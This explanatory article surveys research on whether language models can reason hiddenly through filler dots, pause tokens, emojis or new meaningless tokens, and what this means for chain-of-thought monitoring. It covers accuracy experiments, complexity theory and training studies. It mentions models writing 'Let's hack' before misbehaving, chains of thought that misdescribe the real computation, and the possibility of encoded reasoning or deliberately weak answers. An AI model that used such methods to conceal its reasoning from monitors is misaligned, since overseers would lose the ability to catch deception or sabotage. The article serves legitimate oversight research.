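# Emojis, filler tokens and hidden reasoning in language models: what the experiments show

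## How a chain of thought works and how unusual tokens could hide it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next. On many hard questions, these models do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering. The text between the question and the answer is called the chain of thought, and since 2024 developers have trained "reasoning models" to write long ones routinely. Safety teams and their automated programs also check this text for signs that a model is cheating or deceiving its users.

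Some models answer more accurately when the text before the answer is only a row of dots or a count from 1 to 50, even though both uses seem to require text that means something. A model could just as well use emojis. If the model does useful computation while it processes such tokens, a person reading them learns nothing about that computation.

### From a question to an answer

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, 1,500 questions of the form "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" Answering this one takes recalling two numbers, 74 for tungsten and 6 for carbon, and adding them to get 80.

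Software first cuts the question into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. An emoji becomes one token or a few. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of roughly 7,000 numbers in these two models, and passes it through about 60 layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, and the result stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Every token position has its own residual stream.

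Attention is the part of a layer that carries information from one token's residual stream to another's. In models of this kind, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the stream at "carbon" can take in information about the earlier token "tungsten", but not the reverse. The model uses the top layer's output at the last position to score every token in its vocabulary, then picks the next token from those with high scores. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The model then adds the new token to the end of the text and begins the next pass.

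Information in a transformer moves up the layers and forward along the text, never back down. If the value 74 is first computed in layer 40, the layers below cannot use it, at that position or any later one, unless the model writes it out. The written "74" then enters at the bottom layer like any other token. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper that calls on developers to preserve readable reasoning, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) liken the written text to working memory. They conclude that any sufficiently long series of steps, each depending on the one before, must pass through the text at some point. A person may still be unable to understand that text. Korbak and colleagues expect models to use ordinary language by default, because they learn from human writing, but say a model could come to use tokens with quite different meanings.

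### One question, four ways of answering

| Way of answering | Text between the question and "80" | What a reader gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | (none) | Nothing |
| Written chain of thought | Tungsten is 74. Carbon is 6. 74 + 6 = 80. | Both facts and the sum |
| Filler tokens | . . . . . . . . . . | Nothing |
| Emoji reasoning | 💡 ➕ ✏️ | Possibly the two elements |

To answer immediately, a model has to do both the recall and the addition in a single forward pass over the question. This is hard even for very large models. DeepSeek V3 got 21% of these questions right, and Kimi K2 got 27%. A written chain of thought splits the work across several forward passes. Once the model has written "74" and "6", it no longer needs to recall anything and can start the addition from the bottom layer with both numbers as input.

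A dot token gives the next pass no information about tungsten. But the model still runs all its layers at each dot's position, and attention there can bring in information from the question. The residual stream at that position can then hold something useful for later positions to read. Brauer and colleagues found information travelling this way, from the question to the filler and from the filler to the answer. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points to 24% for DeepSeek V3 with 50 dots, and by about 8 points to 36% for Kimi K2 with a count to 50. This gain over the immediate answer, called the uplift, is real, but both models still got most of the questions wrong.

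Each prompt included five few-shot examples before the question. These are solved questions from which a model can pick up the task and its format without further training. In the filler condition, the examples also contained filler.

The emoji string is an invented example. A light bulb might stand for tungsten, which the filament is made of, and a pencil for carbon. A reader who recognizes these associations can partly follow the reasoning. Three other emojis might stand for the same things by a convention that only the model uses, or they might stand for nothing, and the string would look much the same in either case.

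### Monitorability and faithfulness

Developers read chains of thought because models sometimes write down what they are about to do. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving in tests. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) also notes that the chain of thought can contain things the final output leaves out, including signs of deception. A monitor that sees only the final output has to infer the model's intention from it.

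OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. It stresses that this depends on both the monitor and the model, so a more capable monitor can raise monitorability and a model with more obscure reasoning can lower it. Faithfulness is how closely the chain of thought matches the process that produced the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests the two separately. To test faithfulness, an observer reads the chain of thought and tries to predict the model's answer to a slightly altered question. To test monitorability, the experimenters change something that sways the answer, and a monitor has to detect the influence from the chain of thought.

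*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes the point that a chain of thought can be useful evidence without being a faithful explanation. Its usefulness depends on what the monitor is looking for. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other finding its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Claude gave that explanation after the answer, so it was not a chain of thought. If the same words had appeared in one, they would have misdescribed the method, but a monitor checking only whether the model had done the sum or copied the result from a hint could still have reached the right conclusion. Anthropic also found chains of thought in which Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine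 of a large number, with no internal sign of any calculation. Those would mislead a monitor checking whether the calculation took place.

The opposite failure is reasoning that is faithful but of no use to a reader, such as a string of emojis that records every step exactly in a code only the model knows. A monitor can also fail on plain English. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had the model DeepSeek-14B look for security flaws in computer code. They then blocked the direction in its internal states that tracked the step of identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 when they blocked random directions. This is modest evidence, well short of proof, that the written step had something to do with the answer. A jury of three language models still judged the analyses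 badly, although it had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. It matched the human verdict in 42% of cases, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it in 53%. In one case all three jurors accepted an explanation of a memory overflow that relied on a nonexistent mechanism. Two human experts with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the poor results were at least partly due to the monitor.

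In a second study by Li and colleagues, the monitor succeeded. A prompt stating that an expert favoured a wrong option led DeepSeek-14B to switch to that option, and the monitor correctly identified whether the model had switched in all 22 test cases. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model failed. It remains unknown whether those chains of thought were faithful.

### What an odd token could be doing

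A dot or an emoji in front of an answer might give the model extra computation, because all the layers run at one more position. In that case any harmless token would do. The token might instead carry content in a code, so that a particular emoji means 74 and later passes use it that way. It might also do nothing useful, or combine some of these roles. An ordinary written chain of thought supplies both content and extra computation, and *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) starts from the observation that nobody had cleanly separated how much each contributes.

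To test what the emojis do, researchers can replace those a model wrote before answering "80" with the same number of dots and have the model answer again. Over many questions, accuracy should stay about the same if the emojis only gave the model room for extra computation, and fall if they carried a code. If the model does equally well with no tokens at all, the emojis weren't helping it answer.

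Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied this logic to ordinary English reasoning, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They replaced the reasoning with dots and, in a separate test, had another model reword it. Rewording keeps the meaning but removes any message hidden in the phrasing or punctuation, so a drop in accuracy would have suggested a code. Accuracy did not drop, and the dots gave no benefit. They also cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake to see whether the answer depended on it. Cutting the text changed more than 60% of the answers on algebra word problems but fewer than 10% on three sets of school science questions, so readable reasoning can also have little effect on the answer.

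A fall in accuracy after a swap is not enough to establish a code, because the replacement tokens may themselves lower accuracy. In the experiments of Brauer and colleagues, accuracy on a simpler addition task was about 10 points lower with scrambled letters or numbers than with orderly ones, though neither carried any information about the question. Moving a string between questions would give better evidence. Suppose the model writes one row of emojis when adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and another when adding those of iron and carbon, which make 32. If pasting the second row in front of the answer to the first question shifts that answer towards 32, then the emojis carry content. This test can't be used on dots, because every row of dots is the same. An experimenter has to transplant the model's internal states at the dots instead, and when Brauer and colleagues did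 so, the answer shifted towards that of the other question.

### Supplied and self-written filler

In most filler experiments, researchers supply the dots along with the question, and the model produces only the answer. A gain in accuracy shows that the model can use the extra positions but leaves open whether it can produce them itself. In ordinary use, a reasoning model writes its own chain of thought. To hide its reasoning there, it would have to write dots instead of words and stop at a suitable moment, so only experiments in which the model writes the filler itself can show that it is able to do this.

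Brauer and colleagues tested this with Kimi K2.5, a successor of Kimi K2 whose developers trained it to reason in writing. Each problem was a short chain of equations in which each variable was defined by the previous one. The researchers instructed the model not to reason in words and gave it few-shot examples in which the answer immediately followed the filler. The model kept to the format in 927 of 1,300 attempts. It skipped the dots and answered directly in 21% of attempts, wrote the wrong number of dots in 7%, and reasoned in words in 1%. In the attempts that kept to the format, accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% after 25 dots that the model wrote itself, and 45.8% after 25 counting tokens.

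So a current model can use filler when shown how. This experiment leaves open whether a model would start using it unprompted, either because training rewarded it or because the model had something to conceal. Excluding the attempts that broke the format may also have inflated the results somewhat, if the model broke the format more often on harder questions.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

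Theoretical results apply to all models of a given design, trained or not. They can rule out that dots help with some class of problems, but they can't show whether a particular model has learned to use dots where they might help. Training experiments can show that such learning is possible. Pfau and colleagues did this with a small model, with 34 million parameters, that solved a number-matching puzzle with dots and failed without them. However, the model needed specially prepared training data, so the result provides little evidence about what a commercial model learns on its own.

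Accuracy tests on existing models do address that. An accuracy gain shows that the extra tokens helped, but it doesn't show what the model computed while processing them or that a monitor would have missed anything important. A monitor doesn't need to catch a model adding atomic numbers, for example. A null result supports an even narrower conclusion, because it applies only to the model and tasks tested. The 175-billion-parameter model that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 gained nothing from dots, but larger models have since gained a good deal on other tasks.

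To find out what happens at the dots, researchers have to measure internal states. The logit lens, a common tool, translates a residual stream into the words it most resembles, and can show a value like 74 at a dot. Finding a value does not prove that the model uses it. When Li and colleagues decoded reasoning steps from a model's internal states, a program that saw only the written text did about as well. To test whether a value affects the answer, researchers have to intervene, as in the transplants described above. These methods require access to the model's weights, which outside researchers do not have for Claude, Gemini or GPT.

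Measuring how well a monitor works requires testing the monitor directly. OpenAI built 13 such tests. Some change the model's situation, for instance by planting a hint, and check whether the monitor can find the effect in the chain of thought. Others check whether it can tell which route the model took through a problem with few valid solutions, or use tasks where cheating leaves independent proof. In almost every setting, a monitor that saw the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Any such test needs to include that comparison. The perfect score on 22 cases in the study by Li and colleagues is less impressive because a rule that checked only the final answer also got all 22 right.

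## What extra tokens let a model compute, in theory

Filler tokens, such as dots before an answer, let a model do more computation in parallel. They leave its serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before, almost unchanged. A written chain of thought can multiply that depth.

### Counting the layers

In a 60-layer model that answers immediately, a result from layer 10 can feed layer 11, at the same position or a later one, and so on up to layer 60, where the model picks its answer. The longest path from the question to the answer is 60 layers.

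Adding 100 fixed dots in between gives a 60-layer model 6,000 extra layer computations, because it runs every layer at each dot. But moving information from one dot to another uses up a layer, so any path across the dots still ends after 60 layers. The dots also can't carry information from the top layer back to the bottom, because they are the same whatever the top layer computes.

If the model writes 100 tokens of its own choosing, each token comes from the top layer of one pass and enters the first layer of the next, so the longest path can reach about 6,000 layers. The dots add the same amount of computation, but that computation runs in parallel.

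A layer is an imprecise unit of depth because it contains many smaller operations. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead count elementary operations along the longest path that doesn't pass through anything a person could interpret. By this measure, extra tokens add a little depth, because attention sums over all earlier tokens and summing more numbers in pairs takes more rounds. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the upper bound on depth is 11,322 plus 20 times the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens. Adding 100 dots to a text of 1,000 tokens therefore raises the bound, which is about 11,500, by roughly three.

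### The class TC0

Complexity theory groups problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially (like n² or n³ for an input of length n). Each gate computes AND, OR or NOT, or checks whether more than a set number of its inputs are on. Gates in the same layer work at the same time, so these circuits can do many computations in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

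Parity, the problem of checking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, is in TC0. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that some other problems are outside TC0, such as checking whether two points in a network are connected, or tracking the order of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps.

According to essentially all the known results surveyed in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer that answers immediately stays inside TC0. Pfau and colleagues extend this to filler tokens with a short argument. A circuit with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates can simulate the transformer. Suppose the circuit needs about N³ gates for a text of N tokens. If the question has n tokens and the experimenter adds n² dots, N becomes roughly n² and the circuit needs about n⁶ gates. This is still polynomial in n, and the number of circuit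 layers hasn't changed, so the transformer with added dots is also inside TC0.

The argument doesn't apply to a chain of thought, because each written token adds another copy of the circuit on top of the last. But *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a model stays inside TC0 if its chain grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a transformer can recognize all regular languages if its chain grows in proportion to the input. These are the problems that can be solved by reading the input once with a fixed amount of memory, and the cups are one of them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that T written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates. For the cups, the model would write down their order after each swap, so that no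 single pass has to handle more than one swap.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tests the prediction on small transformers trained from scratch on problems like cup swapping. The models answered correctly at every input length with a chain of thought, but their accuracy fell to chance without it. The paper also proves that replacing the chain of thought with filler tokens cannot raise accuracy above the ceiling for answering directly.

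### What filler adds inside the class

Filler could still help, because TC0 is a large class and a transformer that answers immediately may not be able to solve every problem in it. Pfau and colleagues conjecture that filler helps with problems that have nested quantifiers. A quantifier is a phrase such as "there is" or "for every". The question "Is there a first number, a second number and a third number in this list that add up to zero?" has three, one inside another, so its quantifier depth is 3.

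Attention compares tokens in pairs, but here the model has to check triples. With 20 numbers there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Given 190 dots, the model can compute the sum of one pair at each dot, and in the next layer it can search the list at each dot for a third number that completes the triple. It can do this for all the dots in parallel. Pfau and colleagues argue that, in general, n^k filler tokens are enough for quantifier depth k, because each token can stand for one combination of values. The puzzle their small model solved with dots is of this kind. They note that the general construction needs a kind of arithmetic on token positions that standard transformers may not be able to do at every length.

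Filler tokens can't reproduce a method in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Pfau and colleagues call this instance-adaptive reasoning, and much human reasoning works this way. To use filler tokens on the same problem, a model has to find another method whose parts can be computed in parallel.

### The padding theorems

In 2024, researchers knew that a transformer with filler tokens can solve only problems in TC0, but not whether it can solve all of them. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that it can. In the proof, each filler token holds one assignment of values to the variables in a logical formula, and each layer evaluates one more level of nesting. Attention counts how many assignments make the inner statement true, which is enough to evaluate "there is", "for every" and "for most". Formulas of this kind describe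 exactly the problems in TC0.

The proof assumes an idealized transformer that attends only to the highest-scoring token, or averages over several if they tie, whereas real attention spreads over all tokens. Its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, and its normalization step is slightly modified. Svete, Merrill and colleagues later found in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) that the result depends on precision and depth but, under fairly mild conditions, not on the type of attention or the width of the vectors. The theorem is therefore harder to dismiss as an artefact of the idealization.

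London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, reached a similar result with a different construction. Each pause token, their name for filler, simulates one gate or one wire in a circuit, and two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. The model can again compute everything in TC0 when its precision grows logarithmically, and everything in AC0, a smaller class without threshold gates, when its precision is constant.

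The proof that pause tokens add computational power works only at constant precision. At that precision, a model without pause tokens corresponds to circuits up to some fixed polynomial size, and some problems in AC0 need larger circuits. The proof also allows a separate model for each input length. If a simple procedure has to generate all the models, the proof covers only models of a given depth and needs more than polynomially many pause tokens. At logarithmic precision, the setting in which Pfau and colleagues made their conjecture, the question remains open because nobody knows how to prove strong enough lower bounds on the size of TC0 circuits.

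The theorems also have little bearing on the 50 or so tokens in a typical filler experiment. For a question of 100 tokens, n² means 10,000 filler tokens and n³ means a million. A model that could use filler may also never learn to do so. London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers on parity. Without pause tokens, a standard model did no better than chance by the time the input reached 100 bits. With them it did much better, but only when training included extra signals at the intermediate positions. When they trained only on the final answer, no version beat chance at any length.

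### Moving a written chain into the padding

In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about learning. Their task is a harder form of parity, in which the answer depends on a secret subset of the input bits that the model has to discover. Standard training methods can learn this task when given written intermediate steps, but earlier work had proved that they can't learn it from the final answers alone with a reasonable amount of data.

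Suppose the secret subset has 16 bits. A written solution combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, producing 15 results, the last of which is the answer. Huang and colleagues start training with these results visible and gradually replace them with blank padding. They prove that the model learns to compute the results internally at the padding positions, one round of pairing per layer, so four layers are enough for 16 bits. In their experiment, with 30 input bits, a four-layer model reached 100% accuracy, and each layer's attention settled on the two values it had to combine.

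Four layers in series can thus replace a chain of 15 written tokens. By the same arithmetic, 20 layers would be enough for about a million bits, given about a million padding positions. A problem may therefore need far less serial depth than the length of its written chain suggests.

It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Huang and colleagues trained only the attention weights, fixed the other components by hand and built the tree's structure into the model. They say that ordinary reasoning has no such ready-made hierarchy to guide training.

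### Why emojis can do more than dots

A fixed row of dots carries no information, but a model that can choose among 1,000 emojis can encode up to about 10 bits in each one (2 to the power of 10 is 1,024). A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. An atomic number needs only about 7 bits, so a single emoji can encode it. The emoji then enters the next pass at the first layer, just as a written "74" would, which gives the model an extra serial step.

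An emoji can carry at most ten bits, while a residual stream vector of 7,000 numbers at 16 bits each holds 112,000. But attention still gives later positions access to the earlier residual streams, layer by layer, so the emoji only has to pass on the result that the lower layers are missing. If the model nearly always picks the same emoji, or picks one for reasons unrelated to the problem, the emoji carries almost nothing useful.

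Self-written filler of variable length falls between dots and emojis. A model that writes anywhere from 0 to 100 dots can convey up to about 7 bits in total by where it stops. It gains very little depth, because the text before each decision to stop or continue is just the question and a known number of dots, so a circuit could compute all 101 decisions in parallel. Only the final answer depends on them, which makes two passes in a row, or about 120 layers. Brauer and colleagues prescribed the number of dots in their test of self-written filler, so the model had little chance to convey even these few bits.

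| Text before the answer, in a 60-layer model | Most information the choice of tokens can carry | Longest path, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 60 |
| 100 supplied dots | 0 bits | 60 |
| 0 to 100 self-written dots | About 7 bits in total | About 120 |
| 100 emojis chosen from 1,000 | About 1,000 bits | About 6,000 |
| 100 tokens chosen from 100,000 | About 1,700 bits | About 6,000 |

Emojis and words give a model the same serial depth, but they differ in whether a reader can follow the steps. The two published measures of hidden depth treat unreadable steps differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which points in a computation count as interpretable. If nobody can interpret the chain of thought, the hidden path runs through all of it, and 100 unreadable tokens would raise the measured hidden depth of Gemma 3 27B from about 11,500 to more than a million. Sheffield,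 Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a token as interpretable if the model first learned its meaning from human-made data, even if later training makes the chain of thought illegible. Emojis would meet this condition, so the figure would stay at about 11,500.

Sheffield and colleagues chose their rule so that developers can work out the depth before training a model, and they accept that it misses garbled reasoning. Their figure is therefore the wrong one to use for encoded emojis. Their rule does exclude newly invented tokens, such as the abstract ones that *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains a model to reason in.

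### Long reasoning in secret

The filler results can seem reassuring for oversight. Dots add no layers, so a long plan against the users, in which each step builds on the last, would still have to appear in the text. On this view, the experiments with dots are evidence against long secret reasoning, because they succeed on problems that split into independent parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add some theoretical support. If widely believed conjectures hold, low-depth circuits cannot solve some planning problems. London and Kanade also think the risk of deception through pause tokens is limited. They expect models to write meaningful tokens by default, partly because the training data shows reasoning one step at a time.

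The point about depth holds for fixed filler, but how reassuring it is depends on how much computation fits into the layers, and models have many. Sheffield and colleagues' approximate formula for the depth of a standard transformer gives about 4,700 elementary operations for 60 layers, vectors of 7,000 numbers and a text of 1,000 tokens. The highest figure they found for an open model that reasons in text was about 17,000. Nobody knows how to convert these numbers into steps of a plan, but deciding to give a deliberately weak answer might take only a few steps.

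Model designers can also increase the number of layers a computation passes through. A looped transformer does this by running the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that, under standard conjectures, looping lets a padded model solve problems outside TC0. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as adding workspace and recurrence as adding sequential depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has stated that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it.

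Parallel work can also reduce the depth a model needs. In the cups problem, a model can combine 16 swaps by merging them in pairs, which takes four rounds instead of 15. The problem is believed to lie outside TC0 only because the series of swaps can grow without limit, and 60 layers could be plenty for a series of practical length. Extra positions might also let a model finish a step in three layers instead of five, which leaves more layers for the rest. A model can also prepare a later step before it has the result of an earlier one. If the second step depends on which of ten results the first one gives, the model can use ten groups of dots to prepare the second step for all ten, then keep the one it needs. Preparing for three such results in a row takes 1,000 groups, so this method would extend a short plan somewhat but could not support a long one.

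The two large models that Brauer and colleagues tested gained from filler even though nobody had trained them to use it. This weakens another reason for comfort, which was that filler seemed too hard to learn by accident because small models needed so much special training to use it. The limit on depth is still a safeguard, but only against tokens that carry no information. A model that reasons in an emoji code can take as many dependent steps as it writes tokens.

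## Training models to reason through meaningless tokens

Filler tokens can give a transformer room for extra computation, but it still has to learn to use that room. Pfau and colleagues first clearly showed in 2024 that a transformer can learn this, using two puzzles designed so that filler should help. Their model learned only after seeing written solutions of a particular kind. Researchers who have since tried to teach larger models have mostly had the same difficulty.

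### Three inputs that add up to zero

In the puzzle 3SUM, a model gets a list of inputs and must determine whether any three add up to zero. Each input is a short row of digits. The digits in each position are added separately and the tens are dropped, so 7 + 3 makes 0. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three inputs add up to zero. Their first digits give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and their second digits give 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. Both count as 0, so the answer is "True".

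With six dots after the list, a model can give each pair of inputs a dot of its own.

| Dot | Pair | Sum | Third input needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 + 10 | 11 | 99 | No |
| 2 | 01 + 73 | 74 | 36 | No |
| 3 | 01 + 27 | 28 | 82 | No |
| 4 | 10 + 73 | 83 | 27 | Yes |
| 5 | 10 + 27 | 37 | 73 | Yes |
| 6 | 73 + 27 | 90 | 10 | Yes |

The model can compute the sums in one layer, search for the missing inputs in the next, and check at the last position whether any search succeeded. A trained model doesn't necessarily work this way.

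Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on 10 million puzzles and tested it on 2,000. The model was built like Meta's Llama models but started from random weights. Half of the training examples had dots between the puzzle and the answer, and half had a written chain of thought that listed the pair sums, much like the table. In the test, the model got only dots after each puzzle. For comparison, they trained other models to answer immediately, with 25 passes through the data instead of five, so that a poor result was unlikely to come from too little training.

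With six inputs of three digits each, the models solved the puzzle with or without dots. With 12 inputs, which form 66 pairs and 220 triples, accuracy was 100% with dots but only 66% without them, close to the rate from guessing. The success on six inputs shows that the models without dots could handle the format and failed only when the puzzle got harder.

The gap shows what the models learned in training, not necessarily the limit of what a four-layer model could represent. By one theoretical estimate, a transformer with 10 million parameters could solve 3SUM for lists of up to 10,000 inputs without filler, though Pfau and colleagues consider this far too generous. They made the task easier by giving the model each input as a ready-made vector instead of ordinary text.

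They lengthened each input as well as the list. With eight inputs, dots helped only when each input had at least six digits. They therefore expected adding whole numbers to be too simple for large models to benefit from filler. This was too pessimistic, since DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 did benefit from filler when adding atomic numbers, though the models also had to recall the numbers.

### A list in disguise

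In the other puzzle, 2SUM-Transform, the model has to count the pairs of inputs that add up to zero. A standard transformer can do this in a single forward pass, so Pfau and colleagues disguised the inputs. They shifted every digit using one of ten fixed sets of offsets, and revealed which set only in the last token of the question. The model therefore cannot undo the shift at the original positions of the inputs, which come before that token. The task resembles reading a long document with a question at the end.

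The filler here repeated the disguised list, with a dot after each input, so the model could process every input a second time with the offsets available. Accuracy was 78.7% without filler, 93.6% with it, and 95.1% with a chain of thought that wrote out the undisguised inputs. The filler therefore produced about nine tenths of the improvement that the written steps did. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%, and the models reached 75% early in training, so the model without filler had learned little beyond which answers are common.

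The runs varied a good deal, so these results are the best of five. They show that a model can learn to use the repeated list, but not that it does so reliably. Unlike a row of dots, a repeated list is also not meaningless. It adds no new information to the question, but it gives the model another copy of each input to work on.

### Why dots alone were not enough

When Pfau and colleagues trained their model on 3SUM with dots only, on lists of 14 inputs, accuracy stayed near 71% in all three runs, no better than the models without filler. The correct output at a dot is the next dot, which provides no feedback about pair sums. The only useful feedback is on the final "True" or "False", and from that the model would have to learn both to compute the sums and to search them. A chain of thought that lists the sums gives feedback at every position. Once the model has learned to compute sums by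 writing them out, it can apparently also compute them where it must write dots.

The kind of written solution used in training also mattered. The researchers also prepared chains of thought that worked through the triples one digit at a time and moved to the next digit only if the previous one added up to zero. This avoids unnecessary sums but makes each step depend on the last, which fixed dots cannot reproduce. In eight of nine runs, a model trained on these solutions did no better with dots than a model without dots. In the other run, on lists of ten inputs, the model scored above 95%, but it still scored 93% with only a tenth of the dots, so it had barely used them.

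Much human reasoning is also serial, so Pfau and colleagues made their forecast for large language models conditional. They expected these models to start using filler if ordinary text contains enough problems that split into parallel parts and enough worked solutions that show the split.

### Pause tokens

Half a year earlier, in *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) had added extra tokens from the start of training. Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge amount of general text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Goyal's team added a pause token to the vocabulary and pretrained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, with pauses at a random 10% of the positions. They trained the models to predict only the real text, not the pauses. They then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks,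 with 10 or 50 pauses between each question and its answer.

The table gives the larger model's scores on five of the tasks, in percent. Where there are two figures, the first is for 10 pauses and the second for 50.

| Task | No pauses | Pauses in fine-tuning only | Pauses in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 36.4 | 36.6 / 40.2 | 51.7 / 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 28.8 / 28.7 | 34.8 / 32.3 |
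| Natural Questions (recalling facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 / 23.9 | 24.9 / 26.9 |
| Web Questions (recalling facts) | 13.7 | 9.0 / 12.4 | 13.8 / 16.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 7.5 | 6.9 / 6.5 | 8.5 / 7.7 |

With pauses in both stages, the larger model improved on eight of the nine tasks and the smaller one on six. The larger model's gain of almost 20 points on SQuAD did not appear in the smaller model, and the one-point improvement on GSM8K is about as large as the variation between runs. Adding pauses only in pretraining clearly helped on just two tasks. Goyal and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from computation at the pauses while the model was answering, not from better pretraining. The model also came to depend on the pauses, and its scores fell sharply when the researchers left them out at test time.

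Fine-tuning with pauses, the practical option because it can be applied to existing models, helped a little on some tasks and hurt on others. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, because the model has to predict the next token at every position without delay, and that a short round of fine-tuning does not undo this bias. They did not test this explanation.

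Results for newer models are much the same. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, pause tokens after the question lowered its average mathematics score by 0.9 points and raised its programming score by 1.4. Pause tokens between the steps of the written solutions raised both scores by 2.5 points. However, most of the gain in mathematics comes from a single set of 40 competition problems, where the model solved four more.

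Kim and colleagues attribute these gains largely to the training itself. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model has to predict the start of the next step from the position where the last step ends, and learning this overwrites some of what it knew before. If a pause separates the steps, the model makes that prediction at the pause instead and retains more of its earlier knowledge. In a small artificial test, a model that learned a second task with pauses forgot much less of the first. In another experiment, the researchers used pauses only to calculate the training updates, never in the model's own responses. Average accuracy still rose by 1.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter one. A model can therefore benefit from training with pauses even if it computes nothing useful at them when it answers.

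### A vocabulary of 64 new tokens

A pause token is always the same, so choosing it conveys no information. *Thinking Without Words*, from researchers at IBM, gives a model 64 new tokens that have no meaning at first. The model writes a sequence of up to 128 of them, then answers in ordinary language. The method is meant to save the time and computing power that a long written chain of thought takes. The training does not reward the model for concealing its reasoning.

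The model first has to learn to use the new tokens. The IBM team gives it a question, a written chain of thought, a row of the new tokens and the answer. The new tokens can attend to the written reasoning but the answer can't do so directly, so anything it needs from the reasoning has to pass through the internal states at the new tokens. The team then removes the written reasoning, has the model generate a row of the new tokens from the question alone, and trains it on that row together with the correct answer.

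After three rounds of this warm-up, the team uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. Another language model grades the responses, and the updates apply to both the answer and the new tokens before it.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B trained to reason through meaningless tokens scored 90.8% and used an average of 144 tokens per problem, including the answer. With comparable training in written reasoning, the same model scored 92.6% but used 1,671 tokens. It had scored 82.4% before either kind of training. The gap was smaller for the larger Qwen3-32B, which scored 94.6% with meaningless tokens and 95.0% with written reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 50.5% using 174 tokens with the first kind of training and 51.5% using 1,382 tokens with the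 second.

The model may still have done some of its reasoning in ordinary text. On problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, it used 3,438 tokens on average. At most 128 of them could be new ones, so nearly everything it wrote was ordinary text. In some of the published examples for easier problems, the model also names a formula in its answer and works through a line of it. The researchers switched off the Qwen models' built-in thinking mode, so the comparison is not with the best written reasoning those models can do.

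It is also unclear how much the new vocabulary contributes. The IBM team tested a rival method that gradually deletes the written steps during training and adds no new tokens. That method scored 88.6% on MATH-500 with 169 tokens, while the model with the new vocabulary scored 88.0% with 173 tokens before reinforcement learning. The team did not try reinforcement learning after the deletion method, so we don't know how much it would have helped.

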